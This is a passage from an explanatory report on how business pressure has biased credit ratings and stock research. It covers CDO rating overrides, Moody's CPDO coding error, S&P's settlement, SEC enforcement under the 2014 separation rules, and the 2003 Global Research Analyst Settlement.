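Banks then repeated the process with collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds cut into layers in the same way, and the pooled bonds were often layers of earlier mortgage pools. Errors grow with each round. Coval and colleagues simulated CDOs built from the middle layers of other CDOs. When they raised the default rate on the original bonds from 5 to 7.5 percent, the rating of those bonds fell two grades, but the rating of the second-round CDO's middle layer fell nine, from AAA to BBB-.

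### Overrides on top of the model

Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three largest agencies, which they don't name, on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency's credit risk model allowed to be AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The model allowed 63.4 percent on average, and the agency granted 75.5 percent. When the agency overrode the model, it raised the AAA share 84 percent of the time. The average override reached 18.2 percentage points in 2007, the last year of the sample.

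| What the CDO held | Share rated AAA | Override, in percentage points | AAA layers downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 72.6% | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 72.8% | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 79.8% | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 71.5% | 14.7 | 63.0% |

The agencies had never promised to follow their models exactly. Fitch, in its published method, described ratings as the result of a formal committee process, and a committee might reasonably give credit for an experienced manager, insurance or a reserve of cash. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the differences in overrides between CDOs, and a separate analysis of each deal's cash flows did not explain them either.

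The overrides were largest for the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6 to 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, where the model result was already about 85 percent, the average override was close to zero. That pattern alone doesn't prove pressure, because committees correcting a noisy model with better information would also have raised the lowest results most. But their overrides should then have made the ratings more accurate. Instead, CDOs with larger overrides later suffered worse downgrades, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO and the year of issue. With their full set of controls, an extra 10 percentage points of override was associated with about 21 percent higher odds of a deeper downgrade.

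They also found that the agency had relaxed one of the model's inputs, the highest default probability it accepts for each grade. Each agency publishes these limits. In the final version of their study, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that 91.2 percent of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the agency's published standard for AA. Around that month the agency began applying its published standard to new CDOs, but it kept judging older ones by the looser standard. They could find no announcement of a change. After accounting for both the overrides and the looser standard, the average AAA layer had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

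### Two teams with the same model

A rating agency has one group of staff who rate new securities and another, called surveillance, who monitor them afterwards. The rating group deals with the banks and helps bring in business, while surveillance has much less contact with clients. Both groups use the same model.

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang used this to compare staff with different incentives. They took 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating. The surveillance staff assumed a higher correlation between defaults than the rating staff did for 58.6 percent of the CDOs, and a lower one for 38.9 percent. They judged the assets in the pool to be at least one grade worse in 36.8 percent of cases, and at least one grade better in 9.9 percent. Overall, the surveillance staff's figures implied about 5 percent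 more risk.

Two innocent explanations don't account for why the second assessment was more pessimistic. Banks often hadn't finished buying the assets when the agency rated the CDO, so the pool could have changed, but the gap also appeared in pools that were complete or nearly so. Falling house prices in 2007 can't explain the gap either, because it had opened before then. The correlation gap was about zero in the early years of the sample and grew from 2005 to 2007.

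The surveillance staff were also more accurate. The more they raised the correlation assumption, the more likely the AAA layers were to be severely downgraded later. With their figures, 19.7 percent of the CDOs had at least one AAA layer that failed the agency's test for that grade, yet those layers were still rated AAA when the surveillance reports came out. Griffin and Tang take this as a sign that the agency ignored its own staff. That is plausible, although an agency might need time to act on a first report.

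### The coding error at Moody's

In 2006 Moody's began rating a new product that held no mortgages, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). A CPDO insured indices of corporate debt against default, used leverage to magnify the gains and losses, and promised investors about two percentage points more than the standard interbank interest rate. Moody's had to build a model from scratch, and by the end of the year it had rated the notes of twelve CPDO issuers.

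In January 2007 a Moody's analyst in New York discovered a coding error while checking why the model's results differed from those of an investment bank's model. The error had raised the model's results for eleven of the twelve issuers by 1.5 to 3.5 grades, according to the SEC's investigation (SEC, 2010). The affected notes had a face value of just under $1 billion.

Moody's corrected the code in February but did not change the ratings. One member of the European rating committee wrote that the risk to the firm's reputation was so important that he or she was inclined to "minimize ratings impact and accept unstressed parameters that are within possible ranges". In other words, the committee could offset the correction with assumptions that were still defensible, so that nobody would suspect a bug. In April the committee voted against downgrading the notes. The SEC found that the members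 had considered bad press about another Moody's method, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and their wish not to prove a competitor's criticism right.

The committee's written principles barred all of this, stating that Moody's would not hold back a rating action because of its effect on Moody's, an issuer or an investor. In June 2007 Moody's submitted these principles to the SEC in its application to register as a rating agency. The executive who certified the application did not know what the committee had done.

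The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008 and attributed the decision to market conditions. The error became public only in May, when the Financial Times reported it. Moody's then investigated and dismissed three managers. The SEC decided against a fraud case because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction over a committee that met in France and the UK.

The original mistake seems to have been innocent, and the SEC's account mentions no client pressing for the vote. Separating analysts from sales staff would not have helped, because the analysts themselves were protecting the firm's reputation. An independent reviewer with the power to reopen the ratings might have helped.

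### S&P's model update

The US government sued S&P in 2013. Stuart Delery, then the acting associate attorney general, said the central allegation was that S&P limited, adjusted and delayed updates to its criteria and models to preserve market share and profits. S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, with half going to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia.

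S&P also accepted the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which describes how business goals influenced work on the software it used to rate CDOs. In 2004 the head of the global CDO group set two goals for the next version, which were to have little effect on one profitable type of riskier CDO and to improve results for some investment-grade deals by two to three grades so that S&P could win more of that market. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought they would hurt S&P's business. He also had his group test a table of default assumptions with customers, though S&P never adopted the table.

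S&P planned to release the new version of its CDO model some time after 11 July 2005. It first sent details to several investment banks, and one replied that S&P would lose its advantage on CDOs with lower-rated assets without gaining elsewhere. On 20 July the manager in charge of the CDO group reported that the launch had been "toned down and slowed down", and cited the bank's comment that S&P would miss business.

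In early 2007 managers at S&P also overruled the staff who monitored mortgage securities. On 7 February these staff recommended a public warning on layers of about 30 securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, and an internal watch on about 20 more. Five days later a committee that included staff who rated new deals limited the warning to layers of 11 securities. The head of the monitoring group wrote at the time that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were preventing downgrades out of concern for the business. S&P kept rating CDOs full of subprime securities without allowing for the downgrades it expected until 10 July, when it issued warnings on 612 layers of such securities.

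The Justice Department called all this an admission that business concerns affected S&P's models. S&P accepted the facts but did not admit breaking the law, and its spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2015) that the settlement contained no finding that it had. Managers clearly weighed market share when they designed and scheduled the model, but the agreed facts don't show how many ratings would have been lower otherwise.

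### The walls the agencies already had

Before 2008, S&P had written rules meant to keep business interests out of its ratings. Its code of practice, published in September 2004, barred fees and business relationships from influencing ratings. A "firewalls" policy of November 2005 forbade employees to try to influence an analyst's opinion by mentioning a client's commercial relationship with the company. In early 2006, S&P also said publicly that it had formally separated its commercial and analytical work since 2004.

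SEC staff began examining S&P, Moody's and Fitch at the end of 2007 and published their findings in July 2008. All three agencies had policies restricting analysts from discussing fees with issuers. But according to Gallagher, the policies still let key participants in the rating process take part in fee discussions, and some analysts did. The agencies apparently made no effort to shield analysts from emails about fees and revenue, so analysts seemed to know what a deal was worth to the firm. The agencies also do not seem to have taken steps to keep concern about market share from influencing ratings or rating criteria.

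Internal checks were also weak. One agency audited its mortgage and CDO groups internally with a one-page checklist of whether the files were complete. The agency could produce only four cases in which the reviewer had sent findings to management, and no response to any of them. Managers at another agency put some models into general use without first formally validating them. None of the three agencies checked the loan data that banks gave them, and no rule required them to.

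These walls mostly limited what people could say to an analyst about a fee or a client. They didn't block the pressure at S&P, which came from managers who ran the analytical groups and also cared about their market share. That pressure also affected the model and its release date, which can change hundreds of ratings without anyone discussing a particular client. The surveillance staff were better insulated but could only recommend downgrades. The SEC didn't tighten its rules on sales influence until 2014.

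Separating a rating agency's modelers from the people whose pay depended on its ratings could not stop a bank from going to a competitor. Researchers disagree about how much damage this practice, known as ratings shopping, did. Benmelech, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that layers of securities rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which would be consistent with banks picking the most lenient agency. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If shopping were the whole problem, the layers with two AAA ratings should have defaulted less often.

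### Could it have been honest error?

Analysts may have made honest mistakes. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that the company compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang concede that, at the time, the evidence of misconduct was mostly a few embarrassing emails out of more than two million the SEC examined.

Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so analysts had little history to work from, most of it from years of rising house prices. In the example with 100 mortgages, an analyst whose data contained no slump would see a default rate of 3 percent and no correlation. An analyst who calculated honestly from that data would rate 95.5 percent of the pool AAA instead of 83.5 percent. In March 2007 Fitch staff told an investment firm that their model assumed steadily rising house prices. According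 to Coval and colleagues, the staff said the model would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period.

Large financial firms also bet on these securities. Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch together lost about $93 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities, according to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010). These losses suggest that the firms believed the ratings, or at least that their managers did not expect to still work there when the losses came.

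The overrides don't explain the collapse of mortgage CDOs well either, because those CDOs received the smallest overrides and suffered the most downgrades. Without any override, the agency's model would still have rated about 72 percent of them AAA. Most of the damage must have come from the model's inputs, including the ratings of the underlying mortgage securities and the assumed correlations. Pressure may have influenced those inputs, but they would probably have been too optimistic even without it.

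Honest error doesn't explain the rest of the evidence well. A short data history can make a model wrong, but it doesn't explain why staff who dealt with clients chose more favourable assumptions than colleagues with the same model and data, why overrides went upward five times out of six, or why Moody's left ratings in place for almost a year after finding the bug. The scarcity of data probably made pressure more effective, because it left analysts with a wide range of defensible assumptions, and the banks that paid them preferred the favourable ones.

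## Credit rating rules since 2010

In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress told the SEC to write rules to keep sales and marketing from influencing credit ratings. The rules, which the SEC adopted in August 2014, require every registered rating agency to separate its sales and marketing from its ratings work more strictly. The SEC has since penalised at least three agencies for violating this requirement. But bond sellers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and the research so far gives little reason to think that ratings became more accurate.

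### The 2014 rules

The central rule, Rule 17g-5(c)(8), took effect on 15 June 2015. It forbids an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating if anyone who helps determine or monitor that rating also takes part in selling or marketing the agency's services. The ban covers people who develop or approve rating methods, including models. The rule also forbids the rating if any of these people "is influenced by sales or marketing considerations", even if they do no selling themselves.

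A 2009 SEC rule had only kept analysts out of fee discussions. The new rule also covers what happened at S&P before the crisis, when managers considered market share while designing a model. The SEC's 2022 order *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* quotes the agency's 2014 reasoning for the rule. The SEC was worried about clients who press analysts for high ratings and about managers who do no selling but want to protect market share. It called the rule an absolute prohibition, so a rating agency can't comply by disclosing the conflict and promising to manage it.

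The SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), which contains the rules, also deals with analysts who change jobs. Dodd-Frank requires an agency to conduct a look-back review when an analyst goes to work for an issuer, underwriter or sponsor whose securities the analyst recently helped to rate. The review covers ratings from the year before the move. If the agency finds that a conflict of interest influenced a rating, it must promptly revise or reaffirm that rating and explain why. Agencies must also report many such moves to the SEC, which publishes the reports.

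A rating agency's managers must also assess each year whether its controls over ratings work. The SEC expects agencies to consider having someone other than the developers review a new method before the agency uses it. With each rating, the agency must release a form that describes the main assumptions, and the person responsible for the rating must attest that other business activities did not influence it.

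### Morningstar's analysts as salespeople

In 2015 Morningstar Credit Ratings was trying to win business in unusual asset-backed securities, such as bonds repaid from aircraft leases. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2020), its director of business development told analysts to find potential clients and arrange marketing calls and meetings with them. The director also told them to offer these companies an indication of the rating they could expect, approach them at industry conferences and keep following up. A shared spreadsheet listed analysts as the lead on more than 45 prospective client relationships, and senior managers received regular reports on the campaign.

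One Morningstar analyst pursued a company that had stopped answering him. He published a commentary in which he said Morningstar would rate the company's bonds higher than other agencies did, sent it to the company the same day and asked for a meeting. The commentary was in effect an advertisement for a lenient rating, and Morningstar eventually won a deal from the company.

Morningstar's firewall policy only prohibited analysts from discussing fees or negotiating terms. The firm paid $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings, and withdrew the affected ratings. This was the first case under the rule, according to the law firm King & Spalding's client note *Morningstar's SEC Settlement Underscores Importance of Avoiding Conflicts of Interest* (2020). The SEC did not find that any rating was too high, and the rule doesn't require it to.

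Morningstar settled a separate case in which the SEC alleged that its analysts had adjusted key stresses in the rating model for 30 commercial mortgage deals in 2015 and 2016 without disclosing it. The SEC's *Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2022) reports a final penalty of $1.15 million.

Other agencies had similar problems with sales work. Carrier Management (2013) reported that the SEC, in its 2013 examinations, before the rule existed, found four smaller agencies that had not separated their analysts from the business side. According to King & Spalding's summary of the 2019 examinations, the SEC found that a large agency had given analysts a script for talking to issuers about a new product. SEC staff still publish their findings every year, most recently in April 2026.

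### Pressure that got past compliance staff

S&P separated its sales staff from its analysts more strictly than Morningstar did. Compliance staff screened sales staff's emails to analysts about a rating, deleted improper passages and listened in on calls. The SEC's *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) describes how pressure reached the analysts anyway.

In July 2017 an issuer hired S&P to rate securities backed by large mortgages, its first such deal in more than two years. S&P's analysts told the issuer that the safest layers qualified for AAA because the deal provided a minimum cushion of 0.65 percent against losses. On 4 August they found that they had made a mistake in their calculation and that S&P's criteria required 0.75 percent. The issuer had already sold 92 percent of the offering, and it threatened to drop S&P and end the relationship.

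Over the next five days, S&P's sales staff sent the analysts many emails and meeting requests and held several chaperoned calls with them. A compliance official deleted a sentence from one email warning of "major ramifications" for S&P's return to this market, but another official then sent the analysts the full version. The same thing happened with a second email.

The analysts closed the gap by assuming that at least a modest downturn would come within 15 years. At the issuer's urging, they had looked at a feature of the deal that would change the order of payments if the economy got bad enough, and such a downturn would allow it to supply the missing 0.10 percent. S&P's official forecasts covered only three to five years, so the analysts did their own research and concluded that one was likely. An internal review group objected that the analysts had assumed a milder downturn when they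 estimated the deal's losses, but it found no breach of S&P's criteria. A final committee that included new members unanimously approved the AAA rating.

Fifteen years without a modest downturn would be unusual, so the forecast was easy to defend, which makes it hard to tell whether the pressure changed the rating. The SEC didn't have to decide, because it held that sales staff break the rule by trying to influence a rating, whether or not they succeed. S&P reported the episode to the SEC itself and paid $2.5 million. It now bans all contact between sales staff and analysts about a new rating in progress, except for chaperoned contact with certain senior analytical managers. But the issuer had also threatened to sue S&P during a call with the analysts, and separating analysts from sales staff can't prevent threats from an issuer.

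Chaperoning also works only if compliance staff can see the messages. The SEC's *Current NRSROs*, its list of registered agencies, shows orders against six of them on 3 September 2024, including S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The six had failed to keep employees' business messages, many sent on personal phones. They paid more than $49 million in total, far more than all the penalties for breaching the sales rule.

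### An owner on the rating committee

Sean Egan was the founder and sole owner of Egan-Jones, a small rating agency, and also ran its ratings group. In July 2019 a client complained that a rating was late and threatened to take its business elsewhere. According to the SEC, Egan phoned the client, promised the rating that day and said he was replacing the account manager.

The rating committee met at about 4:30 that afternoon. One of its two voting members asked for information she considered essential, and abstained when the agency didn't have it. At 5:17 Egan became chair and another analyst replaced the member who had abstained. Four minutes later the two of them approved a rating of BBB+.

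The client wanted a higher rating. Egan-Jones's policy required clients to support an objection in writing, but this client sent no written support. Egan had an analyst build a new rating tool. The analyst who presented the case again recommended BBB+, but a third committee, made up of Egan and yet another analyst, used the tool to raise the rating to A-.

The order also covers a 2007 rule that bars an agency from issuing ratings for any client that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year. One client supplied 13.9 percent of Egan-Jones's revenue in 2017, and the agency issued at least 39 new ratings for it in the first five months of 2018. Egan-Jones agreed to pay a $1.7 million penalty and more than $146,000 in disgorged earnings and interest, according to Reuters' *U.S. SEC says charges Egan-Jones CEO with conflict of interest violations* (2022). Separating departments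 does little to prevent conflicts of interest when the owner profits from every client and also votes on the ratings.

### Who picks the agency

None of these rules stops bond sellers from shopping for ratings, which can bias the result even if every analyst is fully separated from people whose pay depends on the ratings.

In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to stop sellers of structured securities from choosing the agency that gave the first rating. A board under the SEC would have assigned that agency, for example by lottery or rotation. The seller would still have paid for the rating, and could have bought more from agencies of its choice. The rating industry objected that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that investors might take an assigned rating for a government endorsement.

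The final act required a study instead of creating the board. If the SEC then judged an assignment system necessary or appropriate, it had to adopt the Senate's version unless it found a better one. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the resulting December 2012 report, in which the staff recommended a public roundtable. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never adopted an assignment system.

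In 2011 the European Commission proposed that most issuers should have to change rating agencies regularly, usually every three years. The EU regulation passed in 2013 requires rotation only for re-securitisations, such as CDOs built from layers of earlier securities. After four years, an agency must stop rating new re-securitisations backed by assets from the same originator. It must then wait as long as it had been rating them, up to four years, before it can start again. Small agencies are exempt.

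| Arrangement | Who picks the agency | Who pays | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules | The seller | The seller | Sales rule in force since 2015 |
| Senate's assignment board | The board, for the first rating | The seller | Never adopted |
| EU rotation | The seller, who must switch after four years | The seller | In force since 2013, for re-securitisations only |

Rotation makes an agency less dependent on repeat business, but the seller can still pick a lenient successor. The EU has banned most new re-securitisations since 2019, so the rotation rule now covers very little.

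### Whether ratings improved

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared US corporate bond ratings before and after the act passed, using data from 2006 to 2012. It controlled for the economy and the issuers' finances.

| Measure | Change after July 2010 |
|---|---|
| Odds that a bond is rated below investment grade | 1.19 times as high |
| Odds of a "false warning", meaning a rating below investment grade with no default within a year | 1.84 times as high |
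| Average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% |
| Average fall in the company's share price after a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% |

If 30 percent of bonds had been rated below investment grade before the act, the first result implies that about 34 percent would be afterward. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that agencies became more cautious without becoming better informed. The act had made it easier to sue and punish them for ratings that were too high, but they face no penalty for ratings that are too low. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Moody's and S&P earn more there, so they have more reputation to protect.

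The comparison has no group of ratings unaffected by the act, so it depends on how well the controls account for the recession and recovery. Another possible reason markets reacted less to downgrades is that the act ended an exemption that had let companies share confidential news with rating agencies. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) found that downgrades became less timely as a result.

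More importantly, the study can't show whether the separation required by Rule 17g-5(c)(8) worked. Its data end three years before the rule took effect and cover corporate bonds, not the structured securities at the centre of the crisis. The study mostly tests stricter liability, which pushes ratings down whether or not they were inflated. The separation rule is hard to test because it applied to all the registered agencies on the same day, leaving no obvious comparison group.

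Later research suggests that issuers' payments still influence ratings. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade companies whose loans would become more expensive as a result, especially if those companies were among the agency's most profitable clients. This continued after the large agencies' settlements with the US government.

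Dodd-Frank also made a good rating less valuable by removing references to ratings from many federal rules. *The Game Changer*, a study of companies that buy several ratings, found that companies near the investment-grade cutoff became less likely to seek a third rating after the act. This fits the idea that companies shop less for ratings when a favourable one is worth less to them.

### Agencies that sell other services

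Agencies also sell issuers other services, such as advice on managing risk or on how a merger would affect a rating. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, measured how these sales affected ratings in India, where a 2010 law made agencies disclose what each issuer paid them. Many Indian companies had ratings from more than one agency, so Baghai and Becker could compare the ratings a company received in the same year from an agency that sold it other services and from one that did not.

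Agencies that sold a company other services rated it 0.3 of a grade higher on average, equivalent to raising about three in ten ratings by one grade. The gap grew with the amount paid and was particularly large near important thresholds such as BBB-. Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services were more likely to default within a year, so any extra knowledge an agency gained about a company's strengths by advising it doesn't seem to have justified the higher ratings.

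These agencies had firewalls and sold the other services through separate subsidiaries. The study can't show how the money influenced the ratings. A company might also give consulting work to an agency that had already overrated it by mistake, which would produce the same pattern without any pressure on analysts. Even then, lenient agencies would earn more. Butler and Cornaggia, whom Baghai and Becker cite, found no significant link between fees and ratings in a small US sample, though their estimates were imprecise.

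### Analysts who leave for a client

In *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark, they found that these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving. The analysts did not inflate other companies' ratings, so general leniency does not explain the result.

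The prospect of a job at an investment bank can also make analysts more careful, because the bank may want to hire someone with a record of accurate ratings. In *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), Kempf reported that ratings were 38 to 44 percent more accurate when an analyst's chance of being hired by an underwriting bank was one standard deviation higher. She warns that restricting moves to these banks, without changing how agencies pay analysts, could make ratings worse.

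Kempf also found signs of favouritism towards future employers. But according to ProMarket, she argues that analysts rarely rate the firm that later hires them, and that the bias is limited to their last year in the job. If so, the two sets of findings are compatible, and a look-back review is better than a ban on job moves because it targets the ratings most likely to be biased and still gives analysts a reason to build a good record. However, investors may have relied on those ratings before the review.

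### When investors pay

Baghai and Becker cite two studies that found investor-paid ratings more precise than issuer-paid ones. In one, Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared Moody's, which began charging issuers in 1970, with S&P, which didn't do so until 1974. While investors still paid S&P, Moody's rated the same bonds higher. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing is strong evidence that issuers' payments raise ratings, though a higher rating isn't necessarily a less accurate one. In the other study, Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared Moody's with a smaller agency paid by subscribers and found that the smaller agency warned of defaults earlier.

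The market, however, has moved toward charging issuers for ratings. The predecessors of two mid-sized agencies, Morningstar and KBRA, sold their ratings to subscribers. After new owners took over in 2010, both decided to charge issuers instead, and told the SEC that the 10 percent revenue limit would keep them from competing with the large agencies. The SEC gave both temporary exemptions (SEC, 2026).

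An investor may also want a high rating. Insurance regulators often use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond, so an insurer that pays for a rating can save money if the rating is higher.

### Private ratings

That incentive matters more as private credit grows. Private credit is lending by investment funds and insurers outside banks and public bond markets. It often comes with a private rating, which the agency shares only with the issuer or a few other parties. Callahan (2025) notes in *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* that insurers and institutional investors use these ratings widely and that regulators are giving them more attention.

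In late 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for an unusually large number of ratings, enough to push the client's fees past 10 percent of the agency's revenue. Egan-Jones asked for an exemption from the limit, arguing that the request was unlikely to recur. The SEC refused in March 2026, partly because outsiders can't see private ratings and so can't question them. It said this could increase the risk of undue influence.

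Egan-Jones said it had rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). That is about three deals per analyst every week. Bermuda's financial regulator has removed the agency from its list of recognised rating providers. The SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to resume rating government debt and asset-backed securities, Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported. The SEC rejected its application to do so in August, but Egan-Jones remains registered to rate companies, insurers and financial institutions.

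In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that private loan ratings might be inflated, according to a Financial Times headline in a list released by ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator. The rating agency KBRA replies that it uses the same methods and staff for private ratings as for public ones. It also reports that its private ratings of structured securities have been slightly more stable, scoring 97.7 percent on its own measure against 96 percent for public ones. But an agency that is slow to downgrade its clients will also have stable ratings. Comparing the ratings with later defaults would be a better test, but outside researchers can't do that while the ratings stay private.

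## Stock research at investment banks since 2003

In 2003 and 2004, twelve investment banks agreed to separate their stock analysts from their bankers more strictly than the rest of the industry did. Analysts at those banks almost stopped favouring their employers' clients, while analysts at other large banks continued to. The SEC nevertheless agreed in December 2025 to end the stricter restrictions. The same comparison can't be made for credit ratings, because the ban on rating analysts taking part in sales applied to every agency from the same day.

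### Why banks wanted favourable research

A stock analyst studies the companies in an industry, forecasts their earnings and recommends buying, holding or selling their shares. "Sell-side" analysts do this for banks and brokers, which pass the research on to customers. "Buy-side" analysts work for investment funds.

The same banks help companies issue new shares (underwriting) and advise them on mergers, for fees that are large compared with analysts' pay. If a company raises $400 million and pays its bank 5 percent, the fee is $20 million. *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) reports that median analyst pay at one leading bank was about $1.15 million in 2001, in 2005 dollars. The $20 million fee would have paid 17 such analysts for a year. A favourable report helps the bank sell the shares, and an unfavourable one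 may lead the company to choose a competitor for its next offering.

GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by Congress's audit office, lists what regulators said they found after the boom in internet stocks collapsed. Bankers' evaluations of analysts affected the analysts' pay, and bankers influenced which companies the analysts covered. Analysts also joined sales presentations at which bankers implicitly promised favourable research.

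Economists disagree about how much this hurt investors. One study that GAO cites found that the biased recommendations moved wealth from individual investors to institutions. Others suggest that share prices already allowed for analysts' optimism, in which case buyers did not overpay.

### What the twelve banks agreed to

Ten banks agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement with federal and state regulators in April 2003, and two more followed in 2004. Together they paid more than $1.4 billion. The settlement, which a federal court supervised, also changed how they organised research.

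Research had to be a separate department in its own offices, and bankers could have no say in its budget. The bank could not base an analyst's pay on banking revenue, directly or indirectly, or on what bankers thought of the analyst. Bankers lost their role in deciding which companies to cover, and analysts could no longer help win banking business. Each bank also had to give its customers research from independent firms.

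The settlement still allowed bankers and analysts to discuss the merits of a possible deal, but only with a chaperone from the legal or compliance department present. It also let analysts give their opinion to the commitment committee, which decides whether the bank takes on a share offering, without the deal's bankers in the room.

Each bank hired an independent monitor, and GAO reports that the monitors generally found the banks in compliance. But the barriers sometimes failed. At one bank, the system for blocking electronic messages between the two departments did not work for nearly nine months.

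Other firms had to follow only the industry's own rules, which also applied to the twelve that had settled with regulators. Two self-regulatory bodies, NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, introduced these rules in 2002. NASD's version, Rule 2711, barred bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, and barred firms from offering favourable research to win business. Later amendments kept analysts out of sales pitches and banned retaliation against those who criticised a client. The two bodies merged their oversight work into the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007, and FINRA's Rule 2241 replaced Rule 2711 in 2015.

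| | Settlement (twelve banks) | Rule 2241 (whole industry) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between bankers and analysts | Banned with narrow exceptions, often requiring a chaperone | Each firm designs its own barriers and decides when to use a chaperone |
| Analysts' pay | No link to banking revenue, no input from bankers | No link to an analyst's contribution to banking, no influence from bankers |
| Choice of companies to cover | No role for bankers | No influence from bankers |
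| Winning banking business | Analysts may not take part | Analysts may not take part |
| Independent research for customers | Required until 2009 at most of the banks | Not required |
| Enforcement | Federal court | FINRA and the SEC |

Rule 2241 is stricter than the settlement in some respects. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, points out that the rule requires firms to manage any material conflict that affects research, including conflicts unrelated to banking, and bans them from giving research to favoured customers first. It also covers more than 250 firms that were never part of the settlement.

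### Fewer buy recommendations

Barber, Lehavy and two colleagues examined 438,000 recommendations that 463 banks and brokers made between 1996 and mid-2003. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004) gives their main figures.

| | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| At the peak, in the boom | 74% | 2% |
| Mid-2002 | 60% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 14% |
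| End of June 2003 | 42% | 17% |

Nearly half of the fall in buy recommendations came in the second half of 2002, before the settlement was final. In that period, Rule 2711 began requiring every research report to show what share of the firm's recommendations were buys, holds and sells. Barber and his colleagues credit this disclosure with an important part of the change, along with the weak economy and falling share prices. The largest banks were also under investigation at the time, and GAO notes that their buy recommendations fell faster than other firms' did.

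Disclosure may have worked quickly because it gave firms a number to improve. But a bank could improve it by downgrading companies that were not its clients, so a more balanced mix of ratings doesn't show that the pressure to favour clients had gone. Some of the shift may also have come from relabelling. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, document that many brokers replaced a five-level scale, from strong buy to strong sell, with a three-level one.

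Kadan and colleagues also studied how analysts rated their employers' clients, comparing November 2000 to August 2002 with September 2002 to the end of 2004. In the first period, analysts whose employer had recently underwritten a company's securities were more likely than other analysts to recommend buying them. According to GAO's summary, this bias largely disappeared in the second period. However, the affiliated analysts were still less likely to recommend holding or selling. An analyst can please a client by staying neutral when the evidence calls for a sell, which is harder to detect than an unjustified buy.

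### The twelve banks compared with others

*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) came closest to testing the stricter walls between research and investment banking. It compared the twelve sanctioned banks with other banks from 1998 to 2009. It counted an analyst as affiliated with a company if the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger.

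The study compared each recommendation with the median recommendation of all analysts covering the same stock. If the median analyst said hold and the affiliated one said buy, the affiliated analyst was one step more optimistic. The analysts were all judging the same company, so a falling market could not create a gap between them. Changes in rating scales did not explain the results either.

Before the settlement, affiliated analysts at both sanctioned and non-sanctioned banks favoured clients. Afterwards the bias fell by as much as 81 percent at the sanctioned banks, according to Larocque's summary of the study (2017), and had disappeared by the end of the period. At the other banks, affiliated analysts still gave clients more positive recommendations and fewer negative ones. The industry-wide rules covered both groups, and Corwin and colleagues conclude that they were largely ineffective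 at large non-sanctioned banks.

The twelve banks had stricter walls than the others, but they had also paid large penalties, had monitors checking on them and knew that regulators were watching. Corwin and colleagues attribute the change to the higher expected cost of publishing biased research, which could come from fear of another penalty as much as from the walls.

The bias that remained at the sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while analysts who arrived later showed none. Both groups worked behind the same walls, so the walls can't be the whole explanation, and Larocque suggests a change in culture, hiring or training. At the other banks, new analysts were as biased as old ones. One plausible reading is that much of the walls' effect came from changing what newcomers thought the job was.

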